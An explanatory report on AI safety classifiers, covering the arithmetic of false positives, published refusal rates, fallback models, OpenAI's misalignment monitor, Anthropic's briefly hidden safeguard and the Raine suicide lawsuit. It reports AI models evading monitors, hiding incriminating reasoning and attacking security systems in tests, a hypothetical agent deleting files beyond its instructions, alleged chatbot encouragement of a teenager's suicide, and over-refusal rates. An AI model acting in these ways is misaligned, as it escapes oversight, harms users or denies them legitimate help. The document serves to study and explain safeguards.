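A developer could still reasonably run this classifier if a missed harm is more than about 555 times as bad as a wrong block, because the classifier prevents 9 harms and makes 4,991 wrong blocks. That condition is much easier to meet than a ratio of a million to one.

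Lowering the threshold is a separate decision, because it adds more wrong refusals for each harmful exchange it catches. If the developer doubles refusals to 10,000 when only one harmful exchange is left to catch, at least 4,999 of the extra 5,000 refusals will be wrong. The change is worthwhile only if the lower threshold catches that last exchange and a missed harm is about 5,000 times as bad as a wrong block. A classifier's refusals can therefore be valuable on average even when another thousand would prevent no harm.

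With $H$ at a million times $B$, though, the rule leads to almost unlimited blocking. In this example, refusing all 10 million exchanges would be about as bad as answering all of them. This helps explain why a developer that is very worried about a subject and lacks a precise classifier for it might block nearly the whole subject.

### From one exchange to a whole session

A rate of 0.05% per exchange sounds negligible, but people send many messages. If each exchange has the same independent chance $r$ of a block, the chance of at least one block in $n$ exchanges is

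$$1-(1-r)^n$$

At a rate of 0.05% per exchange, the chance of at least one block in 100 exchanges is $1 - 0.9995^{100}$, or 4.9%. For an automated coding job with 1,000 exchanges, it is 39%. One block can stop such a job, so the risk of interruption in a long task is much higher than the rate per exchange.

Real exchanges aren't independent, because somebody who asks one question about toxins is likely to ask another. Blocks therefore cluster in a few people's sessions, and most people see none. For the same total number of blocks, clustering means that fewer sessions are interrupted, but those that are may be interrupted many times. Anthropic found that its 2025 classifiers added more refusals on chemistry questions than on general traffic. As Tech Jack Solutions pointed out about Fable 5, an average rate isn't much use to developers whose queries tend to trigger the classifier.

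### Why published rates are hard to compare

Developers and researchers have published many figures that look like false positive rates. They count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | Refusals by Anthropic's first prototype | Claude.ai traffic |
| 1.74% | False positives of an improved version covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Claude.ai traffic |
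| 0.38 points | Refusals added by a version covering chemical weapons only | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations |
| 0.073% | All refusals by Anthropic's rebuilt version of that design | Live queries in the first week of use |
| 0.05% | Exchanges that the newest design would have refused | A month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Under 5% | Sessions with any fallback | Early use of Fable 5 |
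| 6.71% | Harmless questions flagged by a Gemini probe | Questions that experts chose because they resemble attacks |

The Fable 5 figure is a share of sessions, and the equivalent share of exchanges depends on how long the sessions were. If every session had one exchange, 5% of sessions would mean 5% of exchanges. With ten independent exchanges per session, it would mean about 0.51%, and with a hundred, about 0.05%. Without session lengths, nobody can tell whether Fable 5 blocked exchanges at a hundred times the rate of the January 2026 system or at about the same rate.

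Added refusals also differ from total refusals, which include requests the model would have declined without the classifier. Most of these figures don't separate correct refusals from wrong ones. This hardly matters on random traffic, because almost all of it is harmless, but some blocked requests will be dual-use questions that the developer meant to block.

The figures of 0.38 points and 0.073% both describe Anthropic's paired input and output classifiers, but the second is about a fifth of the first. One of three differences that could explain the gap is the unit of measurement. Anthropic sampled whole conversations in 2025, but measured the rate per query in its 2026 paper. If conversations averaged five independent exchanges, a rate of 0.073% per exchange would become 0.36% per conversation, which would explain almost all of the gap. Anthropic doesn't give the average conversation length,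 so this is only a possibility.

The two figures don't contradict each other, partly because the systems had different thresholds. For the rebuilt system, Anthropic aimed for a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a much stricter target than the 2025 limits. The rebuilt system also covered more kinds of weapon, which would tend to raise its rate. The 2025 figure rests on only about 19 extra refusals, so chance could have moved it a lot.

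Even a well-defined rate can go out of date within weeks, because developers change safeguards without changing a model's name. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on dangerous biology requests in May 2026 and again on 2 July. GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's hardly changed.

### The safety margin

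Anthropic sets its thresholds low enough that classifiers block some requests it believes are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests the safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A wide margin reduces the number of harmful requests that get through because of small classifier errors. An attacker who fools the classifier slightly may get only harmless content from inside the margin, and has to push further past the boundary to get dangerous help.

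In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way of prompting Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration. Anthropic considered the technique minor and thought it reached only routine defensive work. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

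The decision rule does little to justify this change if $H$ includes only harm from attacks, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. But the US government had responded to the report by putting export controls on the model, and Anthropic had suspended it for everybody. A missed detection can seriously harm a company and its customers even when the attacker gains nothing new.

### Four kinds of cybersecurity request

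A developer has to rank requests by risk to decide where to set the margin. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the four categories its cybersecurity classifiers use. In the table, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and penetration testing means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
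|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Creating ransomware or spyware; sabotaging power or water supplies; stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits; finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
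| Benign use | Debugging; installing security updates; investigating an attack; analysing how malware works | Allow, apart from errors within the safety margin |

The boundary of the prohibited category depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a technique. Defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading antivirus software, to test their own protection. Anthropic blocks these techniques anyway because it judges that attackers gain far more. In terms of the rule, $B$ is substantial but $H$ is much larger.

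The high-risk dual use category covers the daily work of many security professionals. The owner's permission separates a penetration tester from a criminal, but the text of a request can't prove that permission, so blocks in this category are usually deliberate.

The safety margin mostly affects low-risk dual-use requests. Anthropic says it isn't very concerned about these requests, but it blocks many of them so that fewer high-risk ones get through. For example, someone checking which of a company's services are visible from the internet may be unable to get Fable 5's help because the request looks too much like preparation for an attack.

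Finding vulnerabilities can count as high risk or low risk, depending on what other models can do. Once other models can find a given type of vulnerability, Fable 5's help with it adds little for an attacker, and the task moves from high risk to low risk. A threshold that was sensible at launch can therefore become too strict within months.

### Moving along the curve and shifting it

A classifier's blocking threshold determines what share of harmful requests it catches and what share of harmless ones it blocks. Plotting these two shares at every threshold gives a trade-off curve. Changing the threshold improves one share and worsens the other, but switching to a better classifier can improve both.

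SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, built the BioTIER test to measure both. Fifteen experts wrote its 542 prompts by hand. A model should refuse general users on 398 of them and answer the other 144. The 398 include dual-use research as well as the most dangerous topics. Marshall and colleagues run each prompt ten times. They count a response as a refusal if it is blocked outright, or if it leaves out the substance of what the user asked for, as judged by a vote of three AI models.

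OpenAI reported SecureBio's results for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests marked for refusal, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 66 more requests. It answered 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%, or about 5 fewer.

Nearly three quarters of the test prompts are ones a model should refuse, a far larger share than in real traffic, so the test makes this trade look better than it would be in use. In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges, 10 of them harmful, if 100,000 of the rest are biology questions like the harmless ones in the test, Astra's rates would catch between one and two more harmful exchanges and block 3,700 more harmless ones. That is about 2,200 extra wrong blocks for each extra harmful exchange caught, compared with 5 for 66 in the test, though it could well be worthwhile for biological weapons.

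The result doesn't show how much of the change came from the classifiers, because the test measures the whole system and Astra's refusal training changed in the same direction. When OpenAI tested the model alone, its safety score on severe biology requests rose from 0.943 to 0.998, while its score for not refusing harmless ones fell from 0.989 to 0.978. Two points also can't show whether OpenAI only moved along one tradeoff curve or also reached a better one. To find out, SecureBio would have to test both systems at thresholds where they block the same number of harmless requests.

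Developers have chosen a range of thresholds for other models. The Claude figures here are for models older than Fable 5, and the Beam figures come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which used the same prompts.

| Model | Requests marked for refusal that it refused | Harmless requests that it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
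| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |
| Beam | 64.6% | 97.2% |

Between the Claude models and Sol, more safety comes with more wrong refusals. But Sol is slightly safer than Beam and wrongly refuses slightly less often, so Beam's extra wrong refusals don't come with extra safety. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 mostly erred by refusing harmless questions close to dangerous subjects. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes this kind of error to poor judgement at the boundary rather than blanket refusal of biology.

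Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clearest case of a shifted curve. Marshall and colleagues found that between May and July 2026, its refusal rate on requests marked for refusal rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the rate at which it answered harmless requests changed by no more than about two points. In May, none of its refusals were made at the API level, but by July almost all of them were, which suggests that Google had added a filter outside the model.

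Better training can also help a classifier catch more attacks without blocking more harmless requests. Anthropic found that, at a fixed false positive rate, classifiers caught more attacks when they were larger, had more training data, and were trained on data with more kinds of rewriting. After its first prototype, it also wrote a much fuller list of permitted content. The improved version blocked more of a sample of recorded attacks than the prototype, even though refusals on real traffic fell from 44% to 1.74%. Those attacks weren't designed to beat the improved version, so the comparison somewhat overstates its advantage. Retraining Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026 also cut its fallbacks by about 85%.

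Lowering the blocking threshold is a poor way to fix a gap in what a classifier has learned. In the BioTIER test, a single theme, which SecureBio keeps secret, accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts answered by the four Claude models that refused the most. Lowering the threshold enough to catch these prompts would probably also block many unrelated harmless questions. Training the classifier on examples of the theme should block far fewer of them.

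Where better training can't improve the trade-off, information about the user can let the developer block more dangerous requests and fewer legitimate ones. If an account's history raises the odds of harm from each ambiguous request a hundredfold, some of those requests will cross the blocking threshold when the same words from a stranger would not. Proof that the user works for a hospital laboratory lowers the odds.

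## What happens when a classifier fires

When an exchange scores above the threshold, the system can do anything from silently logging it to banning the user's account. How much a wrong flag harms the user depends on the action, whether the user knows the system has acted, and whether they lose unfinished work.

### Logging and delay

If the system only logs a flag, the user gets the answer as usual and sees no sign of the flag. Anthropic's trial of its probe on Sonnet 4.5 traffic worked this way. A false positive does no immediate harm, though it may count against the account later. If the flag is correct, the user already has the harmful answer, and the developer can only try to stop the next one.

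OpenAI, for example, delays some answers from GPT-5.6 to give a second check time to finish. In Codex, its coding agent, users see a notice that the request "requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time". If the check finds nothing wrong, the user gets the answer late. Otherwise, the user sees "This content can't be shown". Some users can skip the wait by retrying with the less capable GPT-5.6 Luna.

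Delays are more disruptive when they apply to a whole account. If someone has recently sent many biology or hacking requests that looked risky, OpenAI may check everything they send to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, whatever the subject. A virologist who asks about respiratory infections in the morning could have to wait for help formatting a spreadsheet in the afternoon. The extra checks are temporary, but new flags extend them, so they could last indefinitely for someone whose work triggers flags every day.

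### Pausing the chat or switching models

When Anthropic's classifiers blocked a message to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the user could edit it, send feedback or continue the conversation with Sonnet 4, according to the company's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*. Sonnet 4 was an older model that posed less risk of helping with weapons. The classifiers sometimes fired on harmless text that looked like a disguised attack, such as the long strings of letters and digits that identify versions of code. When it launched Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that it had halved false positives since May 2025 and cut them by a factor of ten since it first described the classifiers.

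Anthropic still used this kind of pause in May 2026. In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, a forum user, pell, described asking Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. Instead of an answer, the user got a "Chat paused" notice with a statement that the filters "occasionally pause normal, safe chats" and an option to continue the conversation with Sonnet 4, which was then about a year old. The user could only continue it by switching to that model.

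With Fable 5, Anthropic made the switch to a weaker model automatic, and that model stays selected until the user switches back. Anyone who overlooks the notice can get weaker answers to later, unrelated questions. Switching back can trigger another fallback because the flagged request is still in the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing that message before trying again.

The fallback model depends on the subject. Fable 5 sends biology requests to Opus 5, which is less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. It sends hacking requests to the older Opus 4.8, presumably because Opus 5 is too capable at hacking. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 also falls back to Opus 4.8 on requests such as writing exploits. Requests that try to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which a competitor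 could use to train its own model, get no fallback.

### Cutting off an answer midway

When a classifier fires during an answer and cuts it off, the user keeps the text that has already appeared, which is a problem if the dangerous part came early. A harmless answer can also become misleading if it stops in the wrong place. For example, a guide to cleaning products might break off before the warning about which ones not to mix.

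Bricken and colleagues explain that when software built on Fable 5 has fallback set up, the partial answer stays and the weaker model continues from it. The result may be better than the weaker model could have written alone, because the stronger model has already chosen an approach. For the same reason, a fallback partway through an answer probably withholds less from an attacker than one before the first word.

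### Ending the conversation

In 2024, OpenAI used a classifier to end conversations in ChatGPT's voice mode. The underlying model, GPT-4o, was supposed to speak only in preset voices that OpenAI had created with voice actors, but in testing it had occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. To catch this, the classifier compared the model's voice with the chosen preset as the model spoke, and the conversation ended if the two didn't match.

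OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in the company's tests (a recall of 1.0). Its precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. OpenAI acknowledged that it might be disconnecting more non-English conversations than necessary.

A precision of 0.96 means 1 disconnection in 25 is mistaken, but only if wrong voices are as common in real use as in the test. If half the test conversations contained a wrong voice, the classifier must have flagged about 4.2% of the normal ones. If only one real conversation in 1,000 contained a wrong voice, the same classifier would cut off about 42 normal conversations for every correct disconnection. Both proportions are hypothetical, but OpenAI did describe the unintended imitations as rare.

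Claude itself can also decide to end a chat, without a classifier. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes the feature as a last resort for persistently harmful or abusive conversations, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed. Claude may also end a chat when the user asks it to. Anthropic tells it not to end a chat when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

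Anthropic let Claude end abusive conversations mainly in case they are bad for the model, though it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any welfare to protect. The user can't send another message in that chat but can immediately start a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Ending the chat would therefore do little to stop misuse.

### Astra's misalignment monitor

GPT-6 Astra's misalignment monitor checks for harm the model might cause that its user didn't intend. Astra can work as an agent, using tools to carry out a long task. Suppose a bookkeeper asks it to remove duplicate invoices, and it starts deleting the whole archive. A filter for harmful requests would miss this because the request was harmless. The monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions as well as the conversation, and looks for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions, for example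 by making destructive changes or transferring sensitive data.

The monitor runs alongside the work, so it doesn't delay the agent. But some invoices may be gone before it reacts, and stopping the agent doesn't restore them. OpenAI's misuse safeguards can sometimes act in time, by holding back text before the user reads it.

In ChatGPT and Codex, the monitor can pause a chat and let the user open "Review findings", which explains the concern. The user compares the findings with what they wanted and can let the agent continue if that option is available. The monitor stays active and may pause the chat again. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* advises leaving the task stopped if the user can't tell whether it is safe.

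Some stopped chats can't resume. On mobile, or when a customer has zero data retention (OpenAI doesn't store their conversations), OpenAI may be unable to explain the stop in detail or let the chat resume. Conversations that the monitor stops in the API, which other companies' software uses to reach the model, can't resume either. The user then has to work out what the agent finished, what it left half done and whether any of it needs undoing.

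Asking the user makes sense here because they know what they wanted the agent to do. It would be useless in a misuse filter, since an attacker would approve the attack. But a user who gets many unnecessary pauses may start approving without reading the findings. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells developers that a flag doesn't prove that the agent disobeyed or that the user broke a rule.

When API requests lack a lasting conversation identifier, the monitor can alert the customer but can't stop the conversation automatically. Requests through the Chat Completions interface get no misalignment monitoring, because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there.

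The monitor also relies partly on what Astra writes in its reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in it, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but it may also have received fewer flags because it revealed less in its reasoning.

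Tests that count actions avoid this problem. In one, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. This is better evidence that Astra's behaviour improved, although OpenAI cautions that models' awareness of being tested limits what its alignment tests can show.

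### Restricting the account

After repeated flags, OpenAI may monitor an account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or remove access to advanced biology or hacking help. In more serious cases, it may suspend or ban the account. Some accounts get a human review, but OpenAI calls this kind of enforcement "a coarse tool" for dual-use work.

Restricting an account only after several flags protects users whom the classifier flags by chance, but does little for users whose ordinary work resembles misuse. Suppose a developer restricts any account that gets five flags in 1,000 exchanges. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of a typical user's exchanges, and the errors are independent, the user's chance of reaching five flags is about 1 in 6,000. For a penetration tester with a false positive rate of 1%, the chance is about 97%.

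An API customer may be a company with thousands of users of its own. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if suspicious hacking activity in the company's traffic passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings, provided the company sends a separate "safety identifier" for each user. Without these identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation for seven days, so one person's experiments with malware could take a product offline for everyone who uses it. The company can ask OpenAI's support team to restore access sooner.

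OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests from customers with zero data retention, presumably because it can't go back and examine conversations it hasn't kept.

### What outside developers have to handle

When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic's API returns the "refusal" code inside a response with status 200, the standard web code for success. A program that checks only for errors may treat the refusal as a successful answer and show its user a blank reply.

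If OpenAI's misalignment monitor blocks a request before the answer starts streaming, the API returns a 403 error. Ordinary error handling should catch this, but many programs retry after an error. OpenAI tells developers not to retry automatically, because the agent may already have done something that a person needs to review.

Both companies' safeguards can also interrupt a stream after the software has started using it. This is especially awkward during a tool call, in which the model instructs other software to act, for example to move a set of files. If a classifier cuts the call off halfway, the software can't read it. Bricken and colleagues tell developers to drop such fragments before continuing with another model. OpenAI's alert that a request is paused confirms only that the system registered a block, so the developer still has to check whether the work has stopped and what has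 already changed.

Outside developers used to have to set up fallbacks themselves. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* advised them to write code that detected a block, retried the request on Sonnet 4 and logged the incident. With Fable 5, Anthropic's servers can retry the request, but on some cloud platforms the developer's software still has to do it.

Even when Anthropic's servers do the retry, the developer must ask for it in every request. Developers can easily miss requests that come from a "try again" button or from a second agent helping the first. If several agents share a job, only the one that gets the refusal moves to Opus and the rest stay on Fable, so the finished work may combine output from two models with different abilities. Developers also need to record which model answered, or they may credit Fable with Opus's results when they compare the two.

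At launch, Anthropic didn't charge customers for requests that a classifier blocked before Fable 5 produced any output. By September 2026, it was charging for requests blocked by the classifiers for biology, frontier-model development or attempts to extract reasoning, but not for blocked hacking requests. Anthropic introduced the charges to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and it chose the categories in which its classifiers make the fewest false positives.

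The charge may discourage casual probing more than a serious attack. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* gives the model's launch price as $10 per million input tokens. At that price, 100,000 blocked prompts of 1,000 tokens each would cost an attacker $1,000, which a well-funded group could easily afford. A biologist who attached 100,000 tokens of research papers to a harmless question would pay $1 if the classifier wrongly blocked it, plus the cost of the Opus answer.

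If a classifier blocks an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and the output already received. Anthropic also gives a credit towards the fallback request, because the fallback model has to process the conversation from the beginning.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it promised to tell users whenever one of the classifiers described in the announcement caused a fallback. The system card described another safeguard, which the announcement didn't mention and whose firing Anthropic intended to hide from users.

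A safeguard on Fable 5 covered requests for help with building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train one model across many computers. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective at the task. It could do this by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

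Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous models without equally strong safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers Anthropic most wanted to stop were also the most willing to break that rule.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic later explained why it had hidden the safeguard. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard to find out what gets past it, so the developer has to make it robust, which takes time. Anthropic thought an invisible safeguard could target requests more narrowly, which would let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

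*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) explains the security argument in more detail. Automated jailbreak methods try many prompts and use each result to choose the next. A notice that a classifier has fired is a clear sign that an attempt failed, whereas slightly worse code is much harder to interpret. But the essay also asks why, if secrecy worked so well, Anthropic didn't use it against hacking, where a successful jailbreak could do more damage.

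Secrecy also made mistakes harder to correct. Users can report a visible block that is wrong, and Anthropic can use the reports to improve its classifiers. Nobody could report a wrong decision by the hidden safeguard, or easily tell if Anthropic later widened the safeguard's scope. Understanding AI reported that critics also feared the safeguard would interfere with academic tests of the model, because researchers wouldn't know whether a poor result reflected Fable 5's real ability.

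The 0.03% figure greatly understates how many people would have had reason to doubt the model's answers. Much research on making AI safe uses the same methods as research on making it more capable, and safety researchers couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard. Any of them who got a poor answer would have had to wonder whether it was deliberate. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, wrote in Interconnects that he couldn't trust Fable 5 in his own field. He asked why Anthropic didn't send these requests to a weaker model, as it did with biology.

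Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. In his view, this would increase the imbalance of power while the frontier kept advancing. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

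Anthropic backed down within two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and API customers would get a reason for the refusal. Anthropic revised the system card to match on 11 June.

The change addressed the complaint about secrecy but left the restriction in place. Willison welcomed it but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Lambert credited Anthropic with acting quickly but said this didn't fully repair the trust it had broken.

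Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* had already been moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The work was good enough that the commenter wouldn't have noticed the switch without the notification.

The extra errors may have been temporary. By September, Anthropic counted frontier-model development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates, which is why it felt able to charge for those blocks. This suggests that a visible safeguard can become fairly precise, at least compared with Anthropic's others, after a few months of work.

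## Conversations about suicide and self-harm

A classifier that blocks a request about weapons or hacking mostly protects people outside the conversation, whereas in a conversation about suicide, the person at risk is usually the user. A block may keep dangerous information from them, but it may also cut off someone who has just admitted, perhaps for the first time, that they want to die.

This changes the rule for setting a threshold, which assumed that blocking does harm only when the classifier is wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that the user is at risk, $H_c$ the expected harm to an at-risk user if the conversation continues, $H_s$ the expected harm to the same user if the system ends it, and $B$ the cost of ending a harmless conversation. Ending it is better when

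$$p(H_c - H_s) > (1-p)B$$

If ending the conversation harms at-risk users as much as continuing it, no classifier score is high enough to justify stopping, and a more accurate classifier wouldn't help. The harm from continuing, $H_c$, depends on how the model would respond. Continuing is fairly safe if the model discourages self-harm and points the user to help, but if it has begun to assist with a suicide plan, almost any interruption is better.

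### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which was running on GPT-4o. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods with Adam, urged him to keep his suicidal thoughts from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

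The Raines also allege that OpenAI's moderation system scored everything Adam sent and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. According to the family, the system never stopped a conversation.

If those figures are right, a rule that ended the chat when a score passed 90% would have been triggered up to 23 times, and one set at 50% up to 181 times. But the last image Adam uploaded, which showed his preparations, scored 0%, so a classifier that judged each upload separately would have missed it. A count of flags per week could have singled out his account long before that night.

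The Raines argue that OpenAI could have ended the conversations, since ChatGPT declines to reproduce copyrighted books and blocks some image requests. But users can keep typing after these refusals. GPT-4o's voice mode is better evidence that OpenAI had the means, because a classifier could end the conversation there. It is less clear whether OpenAI could recognise suicidal intent reliably enough to do this well, and the 0% score is a reason for doubt.

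The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the family's suit calls for conversations to end automatically when suicide or self-harm methods come up, along with age verification and parental consent for minors. A user could still say that they felt suicidal without ending the conversation.

### The dropped refusal rule

Part of the Raines' case concerns OpenAI's written instructions for ChatGPT. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to answer requests for self-harm content with a refusal such as "I can't answer that". In May 2024, days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with its Model Spec, which instructed the model to give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to situations that need extra care. The Raines allege that OpenAI made these changes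 to keep users engaged.

The Raines describe the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the text they reproduce covers only content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which doesn't obviously include a user's statement that life feels hopeless. The newer instructions still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. If ChatGPT behaved as the *First Amended Complaint* describes, it broke that rule while following the one about staying in the conversation. The Raines argue that the two rules conflicted, and that a model told never to leave the conversation would end up going along with the user.

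A better argument for outside intervention is that OpenAI's safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions, as the company acknowledged on the day the family sued. ChatGPT might give a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. The Raines cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o on requests for self-harm instructions, where the model's success rate was 100% on single prompts and 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The tests may have differed in other ways too, so length might not explain the whole drop. Still, if the model's judgement gets worse as a conversation goes on, instructing it to be careful isn't enough, and a separate system has to notice when it fails.

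### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

In November 2025, OpenAI answered in court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025) reported that OpenAI also argued that his misuse of the platform was to blame.

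Both accounts can be true, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still give dangerous help in other messages. OpenAI's count suggests that repeating the referral wasn't enough for Adam, whatever a court decides about causation.

A San Francisco judge coordinated the Raine case with about a dozen others in early 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December there were 33 cases, now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a product, the families could win under strict liability by proving that its design was defective, without proving that OpenAI was careless.

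One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, a year after Adam Raine. His family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after he expressed suicidal thoughts. If so, the safeguards OpenAI had added since the Raine suit didn't work in his case, though we can't tell from one case how often they fail.

State governments have sued OpenAI on different grounds. Eight state attorneys general filed suits on 14 October 2026, after Florida filed a similar one in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. A state could win on that charge without persuading a court that ChatGPT should have ended any particular conversation.

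### Why a hard stop could do harm

If a classifier ends a conversation immediately after someone confides suicidal thoughts, the person may feel rejected. They may also learn which words set off the classifier and avoid them next time, making the danger harder to detect. If they open a new chat, the model will have less information about their situation unless the developer carries the warning signs over.

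Anthropic has accepted at least part of this reasoning, since it tells Claude not to end chats when somebody may be at imminent risk. OpenAI's instruction not to quit the conversation fits the same reasoning, although the Raines attribute it to a commercial motive.

However, not all clinicians favour a chatbot that keeps listening. The *First Amended Complaint* cites a September 2025 open letter in which a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to any suicidal statement by saying that it isn't human and can't provide the support the person needs. The message would then direct the user to someone they trust or, in the United States, to the 988 crisis line. This would interrupt the chatbot's role as a confidant without necessarily locking the user out.

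The letter is expert advice, and neither it nor OpenAI's count of referrals measures what happens to users afterwards. The count doesn't show how often people called. To estimate $H_s$ and $H_c$ directly, researchers would have to compare how users fared after a hard stop, a referral and a supportive conversation. A randomised trial that cut off suicidal people would be very hard to justify, so both sides rely largely on judgement about how a person in crisis would react.

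### Responses short of ending the conversation

A system can refuse to discuss methods and still talk to the person. This gives the Raines much of what they want from a hard stop, provided the refusal holds up late in a long conversation. It also avoids most of the objections to a hard stop. OpenAI described this combination after the suit, and eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* lists blocked self-harm instructions, empathetic language, referrals to helplines and encouragement to take breaks during long sessions.

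Handing the conversation to another model could help when the first has started to respond badly. Unlike a fallback model for biology, the replacement would need to handle distress at least as well as the first. It would also need information about the earlier warning signs, without picking up the first model's agreeable tone. A short summary of the risk might work better than the full transcript, though a poor summary could leave out a crucial detail.

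Other options put users in touch with people. OpenAI was considering one-click messages or calls to emergency services, friends or family, with suggested wording, and a network of licensed professionals that users could reach through ChatGPT. These options let users decide whether to contact anyone, which protects privacy but does little for someone who has decided not to ask for help.

An automatic alert could notify a parent or trusted contact, but it could also expose a teenager to a parent who is the source of the distress. Human reviewers could catch some of these cases before an alert goes out, but they would have to read extremely private conversations. Users who know about the alerts may also say less. According to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025), in August 2025 OpenAI flagged threats against other people but did not refer self-harm conversations to law enforcement.

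### Detection errors

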